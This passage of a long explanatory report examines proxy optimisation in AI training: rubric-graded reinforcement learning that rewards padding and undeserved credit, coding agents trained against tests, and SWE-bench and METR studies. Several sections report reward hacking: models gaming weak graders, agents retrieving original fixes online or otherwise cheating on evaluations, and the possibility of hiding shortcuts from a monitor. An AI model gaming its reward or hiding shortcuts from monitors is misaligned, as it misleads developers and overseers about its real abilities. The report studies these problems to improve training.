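The full-dose answer scores 5/15, or 0.33. The cautious one scores (5 + 4 + 1)/15, or 0.67. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the dangerous answer can earn a third of the marks as long as the better one scores higher. Gaps in the rubric are more worrying, because an answer that met all four criteria and then recommended a harmful second drug would score 1.0.

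Developers can also show the grader the whole rubric and ask for a single mark out of ten. This method worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, but a single mark makes it harder to see what an answer earned credit for. That transparency is one of the main reasons to use rubrics instead of reward models trained on people's choices.

### Gains on independent tests

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. They compared rubric-based rewards with a mark out of ten that the grader gave without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's marking biases. The GPQA gain is more trustworthy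 because the test is multiple-choice and has an answer key.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| RL, mark out of ten by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
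| RL, model's rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with a plain mark out of ten, a rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. A model with a reference answer wrote rubrics at least as useful for training as the physicians' rubrics, so developers can produce rubrics cheaply wherever good answers already exist. The criteria for faults in the model-written rubrics didn't help, since the score stayed at 37.2% when the researchers removed them. They suspect that models struggle to anticipate which mistakes an answer is likely to contain.

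Other studies found gains. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 by training it on the kind of question HealthBench uses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that got better results from combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions than from using either alone. The largest gain on HealthBench came from a study designed to find flaws in rubric training.

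### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from a public collection. The four main runs differed only in subject and grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and common in this kind of work, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A training run took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

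As an independent measure, the researchers used a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the grader had just begun to pass and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

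The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Panel's score, weak-grader run | HealthBench, weak-grader run | HealthBench, strong-grader run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak-grader run peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports that it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from the paper's published scores is 19%. The strong-grader run improved until about step 350 and then held steady. Even the weak grader left the model well above its starting score, so in this case bad grading wasted later training but did not undo the early progress. The weak grader's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show that the real gains had stopped.

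The problem also appeared in larger models. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak grader and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these models earned higher scores from the panel. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar trend with other judges. Before training, a model from the same family as the training grader passed about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where an outside judge did not. After training, it did so on nearly half.

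### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and had a model sort them by cause. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size, which the bicarbonate question can illustrate with invented answers:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36%): the answer meets only part of a criterion. Another criterion in that rubric asks for the patient's weight and three blood values. An answer uses only his weight, and the grader passes it.
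- *Unstated content* (35%): the grader fills in something the answer never said. An answer recommends 150 units without giving a reason, and the grader assumes the reason is caution and gives credit for explaining it.
- *Imprecise matching* (29%): the answer is on the right topic but not specific enough. An answer suggests "a careful dose of bicarbonate", and the grader accepts this in place of 150 units over four hours.

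The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The model had apparently learned to write more text that sounds as if it meets the criteria, rather than discovering a single trick like the word "python" in the decimal sums.

A grader can also have preferences unrelated to the rubric. Wang and colleagues introduced one by adding 0.5 to the reward for answers that praised themselves. The model trained on HealthBench questions with this bonus scored 36.1 on the test, below both its starting score of 42.8 and the 47.4 it reached when trained without the bonus. A bonus for particular words lowered the score less, to 44.4, and the model never learned to exploit a bonus for an unusual format. As with the arithmetic triggers, models soonest exploited bonuses for features that tended to accompany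 good answers early in training.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect grader would not fix a rubric that leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the medical model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78% when they judged without it.

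They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, in which about 90% of the points reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only about 9% depend on the absence of errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, misleading or padded. During training, the model went from earning 28% of the points for including things to earning 43%, while its share of the points for avoiding faults slipped from 52% to 50%. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

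Longer answers also contained more false statements, but the proportion of an answer's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how well it met the content criteria. This suggests that false statements increased because the model made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the points would solve the problem.

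Some model-written rubrics reward padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires the answer to use two medical names for the injury at least twice each. Meeting these criteria would not help a parent who wanted to know the age range.

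This problem also affects how to interpret HealthBench scores. HealthBench is independent of the training grader, but it is still a rubric, and about three quarters of its points reward content. Training with the strong grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.2 to 30.8, but when judges rated its answers to the same questions without the rubric, their overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7. Other HealthBench gains from rubric training could also come without any improvement in judges' overall opinion.

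The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it draws the judges' attention to the faults this kind of training produces. A patient who values thoroughness might disagree with their verdict on conciseness.

Separate evidence suggests that the effect is real in medicine but doesn't occur in every domain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. They disagreed about which model's science answers were better, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. One possible reason is that an extra false statement matters less in a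 chat or a story than in advice about a drug.

### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

Using a better grader helps with both problems. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality as judged without a rubric still fell, but the better grader reduced the drop from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

A cheaper option is to stop before the damage is done, which requires a signal other than the grader's score. The researchers propose one that needs no outside judge:

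1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answer without it.
3. Track the difference during training. It shrinks as the model learns to write, unprompted, the kind of answer that the rubric rewards.

In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak grader, the difference levelled off or began to widen again partway through, while the grader's score kept rising. The signal worked about as well for the two larger models. But it measures how closely the model's answers resemble rubric-guided ones, so a developer cannot use it to detect an incomplete rubric.

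In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 75% of the medical points from the panel with the rubric in its prompt, and 25% without it. After training with the weak grader, it never earned more than 38% without the rubric. Some of the gain from seeing the rubric is copying, because many criteria state the fact that the answer should include. But the results suggest that much of what the model learns from this training is to guess what a rubric will contain.

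### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by changing them at every step. Their method, published in August 2026, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time it calculates a reward. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison fair.

Suppose one answer leads its group by three points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5 points. The first lead is worth either three points or nothing, so its standard deviation is 1.5, compared with 0.87 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as motivation for the method and don't claim to have proven that it explains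 the results.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token, checked the model every 20 steps. These are Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B on questions outside the training data.

| Subject and training rubric | Best score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
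| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria raised the late scores by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, while the best scores hardly changed. The largest medical gain, with a 4-billion-parameter model, was 3 points. The method slows the decline but does not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its best point would have a better model than one who dropped half the criteria and trained to step 600. Finding that point requires a strong judge, but only for occasional checks, which are far cheaper than using it to mark every training answer. The method is therefore mainly useful to developers who cannot tell when to stop.

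A developer can also drop too much of a rubric. When 60% was dropped, medical scores fell below those from the full rubric, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same point and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late scores, depending on subject and model size.

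### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses incomplete rubrics more directly, by looking for gaps before training starts. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Their system, RubricArmor, released in October 2026, finds such gaps by attacking its own rubrics:

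1. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that should satisfy every criterion.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that its flaw is serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without a change. The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Accuracy in picking the better answer was 70.1% with rubrics written in one go, 74.0% with those from the best rival method, and 77.1% with the repaired ones. It rose only to 71.7% when a model described possible flaws in the rubric instead of writing out the bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals,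 so the gain came from improving the criteria rather than adding more.

The team then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best rival rubrics. The length adjustment makes it less likely that padding explains the gain.

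However, these are general chat tests, all judged by a model, and such tests can miss serious damage to other skills. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise while training a model to follow instructions, its score on a test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, one of the chat tests that RubricArmor's developers used, stayed at about 10. RubricArmor has not yet been shown to prevent the loss of accuracy in medical answers, where the evidence of incomplete rubrics is strongest. It also relies on a model to recognise bad answers, so it will miss errors that the model does not detect.

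### Small models and no physicians

All of these experiments used models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. On a measure that weighs passes and fails equally, the panel models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human experts. The weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong grader scored 80 in both, no worse than the panel, so the panel may be wrong when the two disagree, and some of the credit counted as undeserved in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved.

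The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, not the long, dense answers that rubric training produces. They also did not compare the overall quality of answers from before and after training, so the claim that medical answers got worse relies on assessments by other models. A blind comparison by physicians would be a much better test, and running it on a few hundred questions would cost little compared with the rubrics and computing power that developers already pay for.

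The trained models were also small, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers ran most experiments only once. A frontier model makes fewer factual mistakes, so longer answers might do less harm to its accuracy. But the judges in these studies were much stronger than the models they checked, and a company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as a judge.

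## Software written against tests

Software developers can check much of their work automatically with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, often within seconds. In 2026, AI systems used tests to complete programming projects that would take a person weeks or months. These projects are the strongest evidence that optimising a proxy can bring fast gains. But tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check, and they don't measure how easily the people who maintain a program can read and extend it.

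### Why tests help twice

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that tests help AI both during development and when the finished model is working. During development, companies use tests to score attempts, both in RL and when choosing between training methods. Later, an *agent*, a model that works through a task with tools, can write a set of tests, run its program against them and fix whatever fails, and it can keep doing this until its budget runs out.

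Tests can help an agent complete long projects even if it gets no better at writing code. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without tests, it has a 0.6% chance of getting every step right. If tests reveal every mistake and the agent has up to three independent tries at each step, the chance rises to about 99%. The benefit is smaller in practice, because real tests miss some mistakes and an agent that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again.

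Greenblatt thinks writing software against tests works best when good tests are easy to write and take little time or compute to run, and when the agent can improve the program a little at a time. Many programs consist of many separate features and meet these conditions. Programs that depend on a clever algorithm or coordinate many computers are harder to build in small steps.

He also thinks AI does far better on tasks where the agent can check its own work than on tasks that only the company can score, during training. He sees a much smaller difference between tasks that only the company can score and tasks that nobody can easily score. Verifier's law is about training and leaves out the benefit of checking during the job.

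### Trials on very large projects

Greenblatt tested agents on two software projects that he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work, by his estimate. In one project, they came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other result was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code in both projects was poor, though he has since developed methods that he expects would make it mostly acceptable.

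Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing instructions for the agents, and he had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to tidy their code and push them to continue when they stopped too early. Even 12 months of work would be at most a third of a project at the bottom of his range. He did not name the projects, so outsiders cannot check his estimates.

Agents did much less well when asked to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, even though this task was also easy to verify. Tests can show whether a change worked but not which change to try next, and the agents were poor at finding promising ideas themselves. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

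Greenblatt described AI's abilities using a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, he estimated that the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. He thought this was around 20 times the horizon on the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems do complex work on their own, and that a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4.

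On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he estimated that the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on software that is easy to verify than on ordinary work at the companies. His figures also depend heavily on the success rate required. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days.

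Greenblatt argues that progress on such tasks should accelerate. An agent that notices and repairs all its mistakes could in principle work on a project of any length, so each doubling of the time horizon should eventually be easier than the last. This is a real mechanism for acceleration, but it requires tests that catch important mistakes.

### Rebuilding existing programs

Greenblatt cites one public example, a compiler for the C programming language that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler turns code into instructions that a computer can run. It suits development against tests because the agent can try it on existing programs whose correct behaviour is known. Critics complained that Claude's compiler was extremely slow, a fault that tests of correct output do not detect.

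Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, provides more systematic evidence. It tests whether agents can rebuild 25 existing programs without access to their source code or the internet. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program on any input. It also gets a sample of the tests, which it can run on its own version any number of times.

Epoch AI then runs the finished program on all the tests, including hidden ones that make up 34% of the total on average. The program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Because some tests are hidden, an agent cannot succeed by storing the expected outputs. The developers also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version of the benchmark.

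In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for analysing evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. The developers estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 6 to 49 times as many hours as Claude took. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they did not meet the benchmark's standard.

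At least one attempt passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and at least one passed over 99% of the tests for four more, according to the paper quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall success rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The developers estimate that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only by rebuilding simpler programs such as a calendar.

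Reports differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder reports that every model failed on all of them, while the paper, as Clark quotes it, says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. They may be using different standards for success, since the developers also describe gotree as successfully rebuilt despite the one failed test. Long attempts remain fairly cheap. One of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months.

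The hidden tests make this better evidence than a score on tests the agent could see. But the original programs are open source, so the models may have read their code during pre-training. Agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that the models had apparently memorised. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it helped.

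A larger limitation is that the benchmark provides a working copy of the finished program, which can be used to answer almost any question about what to build. Few software projects start with such a precise specification. The score also does not depend on whether a person could understand or extend the code.

### Dividing a project into small repairs

One reply to Greenblatt is that these projects are long but easy to divide. Someone who knows little about a program can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the fault and check that the other tests still pass. So a large team could finish the project even if each member left after a few days. If time horizons measured how long each person had to stay, current AI might have a horizon of a few days or a week on such projects, instead of months or a year.

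Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. But he pointed out that a horizon of a week would then be more impressive than it sounds, because a company can run many copies of a model and have them leave notes for each other. He also said his estimates limited the AI's budget to between 1% and 100% of what the human work would cost.

The reply matters for predicting progress because it attributes less of the agents' success to RL. If agents finish long projects mainly because the work divides easily, training on more tests will not bring similar success on work that is hard to divide, such as designing a system whose parts all depend on each other. The reply also implies that agents will make many mistakes wherever tests are missing and will write code that is hard to maintain. Greenblatt's trials are consistent with this, since the agents produced a lot of working but low-quality code.

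### SWE-bench from 2% to 95%

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether AI can repair real software. Its original version contains 2,294 problems that users or developers had reported in open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to fix it by changing the code. The benchmark then runs tests based on the developers' own repair.

When researchers introduced SWE-bench, the best model solved 1.96% of the problems. Most developers now report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have checked for fairness. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had the top score in June 2026, at 95.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the checking removed some unfair problems, but this can explain only a small part of the rise.

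In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

The audit makes the highest scores look suspicious. It implies that about 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of those 82. A faulty test may still accept some correct solutions, and the model could have guessed what the test required. But a model that had memorised the original fix could pass more easily.

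### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Developers usually propose a change to an open-source project as a *pull request*. The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to *merge* it, meaning add it to the project. METR has twice compared automatic tests with this kind of review.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and found none ready to merge.

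Only four of the 15 passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job properly. Apart from failures at the main job, most of these faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. The sample is very small, but the result is unsurprising, since the developers' tests were not written to detect poor documentation or untidy code.

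The reviewers estimated that submissions that passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the original time. Even code that nobody could merge might therefore be a useful start. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the two projects have stricter standards than much other software.

The larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 problems. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR asked them not to penalise missing tests.

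To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores from the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

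Both measures rose as newer models came out, so improvement on the tests reflected improvement in the code. The maintainers' scores appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly, but this estimate is uncertain. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

The study shows that a SWE-bench score of 60% does not mean a model can finish 60% of such repairs without help. It does not show that AI is incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a maintainer objects. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

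METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good code, which may be because they asked different questions. METR asked whether the tests had rejected good code in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found an acceptable patch for only one of the problems. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and it chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests should be more common.

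### Testing whether code can be extended

Developers can make tests cover more of what maintainers want, for example by giving an agent a series of changes to make to its own code. Careless early work should make later changes harder, so the tests can detect the consequences of poor quality even if they cannot measure quality itself.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes this approach. Most of its steps repeat checks from earlier steps, so an agent generally cannot pass a step by breaking what it has already built. When the task is to make a program faster, the agent earns a point only if the results stay correct and the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution. A correct but very slow program would not earn the point.

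Results on SlopCodeBench, a similar benchmark, suggest that agents still struggle with such work. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints and measures how an agent's code deteriorates as the agent extends it. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solve 66% to 74% of checkpoints when only core requirements count, but only 14% to 16% under the strictest standard.

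### Why a fixed reward may stop working

Better tests may solve the problem only temporarily. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model improves. People rarely state everything they want from a program, so every check is incomplete, and a stronger model is better at finding the gaps. Developers therefore have to keep improving the checks along with the model.

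The team judges a verifier by whether it is practical to use at scale, how much of the user's intention it captures, and whether it stays accurate when a model is trained against it. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they capture only a small part of the intention. A language model acting as a judge is also practical at scale and captures more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Human experts capture the intention and are hard to fool, but they cannot review millions of attempts. The team tried four kinds of reward, each for a different kind of programming task.

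When training the model to repair existing software, the team rewarded code that passed the tests. A second model first removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match the tests. Many of the tasks that the model never solved turned out to be faulty rather than difficult. Removing faulty tasks improved results on two of three SWE-bench variants but made little difference on the third, SWE-bench Verified.

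Agents also took shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online. In a sample of training attempts, agents retrieved a solution only 4% of the time, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. RL would therefore tend to make the shortcut more common. The team added a monitor that examined everything the agent had done and penalised suspicious behaviour. Between rounds of training, a reviewing model looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list.

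| Benchmark and training | Passed the tests | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, no monitor | 77.8% | 41.4% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with monitor | 65.7% | 0.7% | 65.0% |
| Average of three variants, no monitor | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Average of three variants, with monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

(The figures for passing the tests are the sums of the two published rates.)

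The model trained without the monitor averaged nearly 8 points higher on the tests than the one trained with it, but its rate of passing without a flagged shortcut was 20 points lower. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of its successes involved a shortcut. A company choosing between the two models by test score alone would have picked the one that took shortcuts more often.

The team used the same monitor to train the model and to decide which successes were clean, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor would also score well. A different monitor or human reviewers would provide a better check.

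**A judge that uses the website.** Tests can't measure whether a website looks good or is pleasant to use. The team first had a model judge the code and screenshots against a checklist. This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which RL depends on. Models trained on judges of this kind also learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

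The team replaced it with a judge that tried out the website. One model planned a series of clicks and other actions, a browser carried them out, and another model assessed the recordings. RL with this judge gave better test scores without the growth in length. In a simpler use of the judge, the team generated four websites for each request and trained the model on the best one. This raised the model's score from 78 to 84 on a test marked by people, whose marks are more independent evidence than the judge's own scores.

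**Reactions from users.** The team also collected about 125,000 conversations between software engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to classify the engineers' replies as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20% of replies expressed dissatisfaction and only 3.5% satisfaction, since people usually move on to their next request when the code works.

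The best training method raised the probability of responses that had satisfied users, lowered the probability of those that had dissatisfied them, and treated neutral ones as ordinary examples. A model trained this way scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the responses equally. On an internal benchmark of software repairs, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. These benchmarks are a useful check because a model could not pass them by pleasing users.

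The result is more encouraging than OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings, probably because of who gave the feedback. A professional engineer who runs the code soon finds out whether it works, while someone who asks for personal advice may not learn for months whether it was good. The Qwen team also avoided training a reward model on the reactions, because they expected a stronger model to exploit it.

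To evaluate whole programs built from scratch, the team had an agent turn the specification into a checklist, write its own tests and give an overall score. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before scoring it, or explained away failed tests. Better instructions helped, but very detailed ones made the results worse.

To check the evaluator, the team gave it up to four versions of each of 104 programs. The version it chose as best also did best on the program's original tests 67% of the time, or 70% when Claude Opus 4.7 was the evaluator. The team then used an evaluator to select examples for training a smaller model.

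| Training examples | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| 9,139 chosen at random | 21.6 |
| 9,139 chosen by the evaluator | 23.5 |
| All 19,050 | 24.8 |

Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model, since even randomly chosen examples added 10 points. Choosing examples with the evaluator added another 2 points, but using all the examples, which doubled the data, added slightly more than that.

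These experiments support the team's view that developers need different verifiers for different tasks. They provide less evidence that every fixed reward eventually fails. The clearest evidence for that claim comes from the run without a monitor, in which honest success fell sharply late in training while the test score stayed high. But the published comparison is between no monitor and a monitor that the team kept updating. Comparing the updated monitor with one that nobody updated would test the claim directly.

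### When an agent cheats on the measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Neither way of counting accurately measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task properly. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 25, or about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. A trend in time horizons could therefore depend more on how evaluators treat cheating than on real improvement between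 models.

Clark reports that in 2026, score-seeking by AI agents contributed to a real security incident and to OpenAI's decision to pause the deployment of a model.

### More code and more finished software

People want usable software, and neither passing tests nor merged code guarantees it. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models then could pass the tests for 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The extra work of making passing code acceptable may explain part of the slowdown.

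A more recent study found much smaller gains in finished software than in code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of releases (new versions made available to users) had risen by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A bottleneck could explain the difference between activity and releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing changes and checking that everything works together. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, developers can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could produce only 56% more. Further gains would have to come from speeding up the other work, much of which is harder to test.

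Alternatively, AI may lead developers to make more small changes, so that activity overstates how much they achieve. Download figures are also hard to interpret. They may mean that the extra releases are less useful, but people have only so much use for new software, and it can take years for a good program to become widely used.

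## AI research steered by a single number

AI researchers measure much of their work with automatic scores, such as prediction error, training time and benchmark results. If AI systems can improve these scores, they can help build their successors, which may then improve the scores faster. This is the strongest case for fast progress because it includes a mechanism for acceleration. Agents have already improved such scores substantially, and some of the gains have held up on independent measures. But much of AI research has no score that is easy to compute, and the evidence up to autumn 2026 does not show that AI had greatly increased the overall pace of progress.

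### Propose, run, keep

The systems that do this work use variants of one loop:

1. A language model proposes a change to a program.
2. A computer runs the changed program, and an evaluator scores the result.
3. The system keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise.
4. The model proposes another change, usually after seeing how earlier ones scored.

In RL, the score changes the model. Here the model stays the same, and the score decides which version of the program survives.

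Small gains compound in this loop. Twenty changes that each speed up training by 0.5% together speed it up by about 10%. But mistakes can accumulate too. If the score varies randomly from run to run, a useless change will look like an improvement about half the time, so a developer needs either a precise evaluator or a second test for the changes the loop has kept.

### AlphaEvolve

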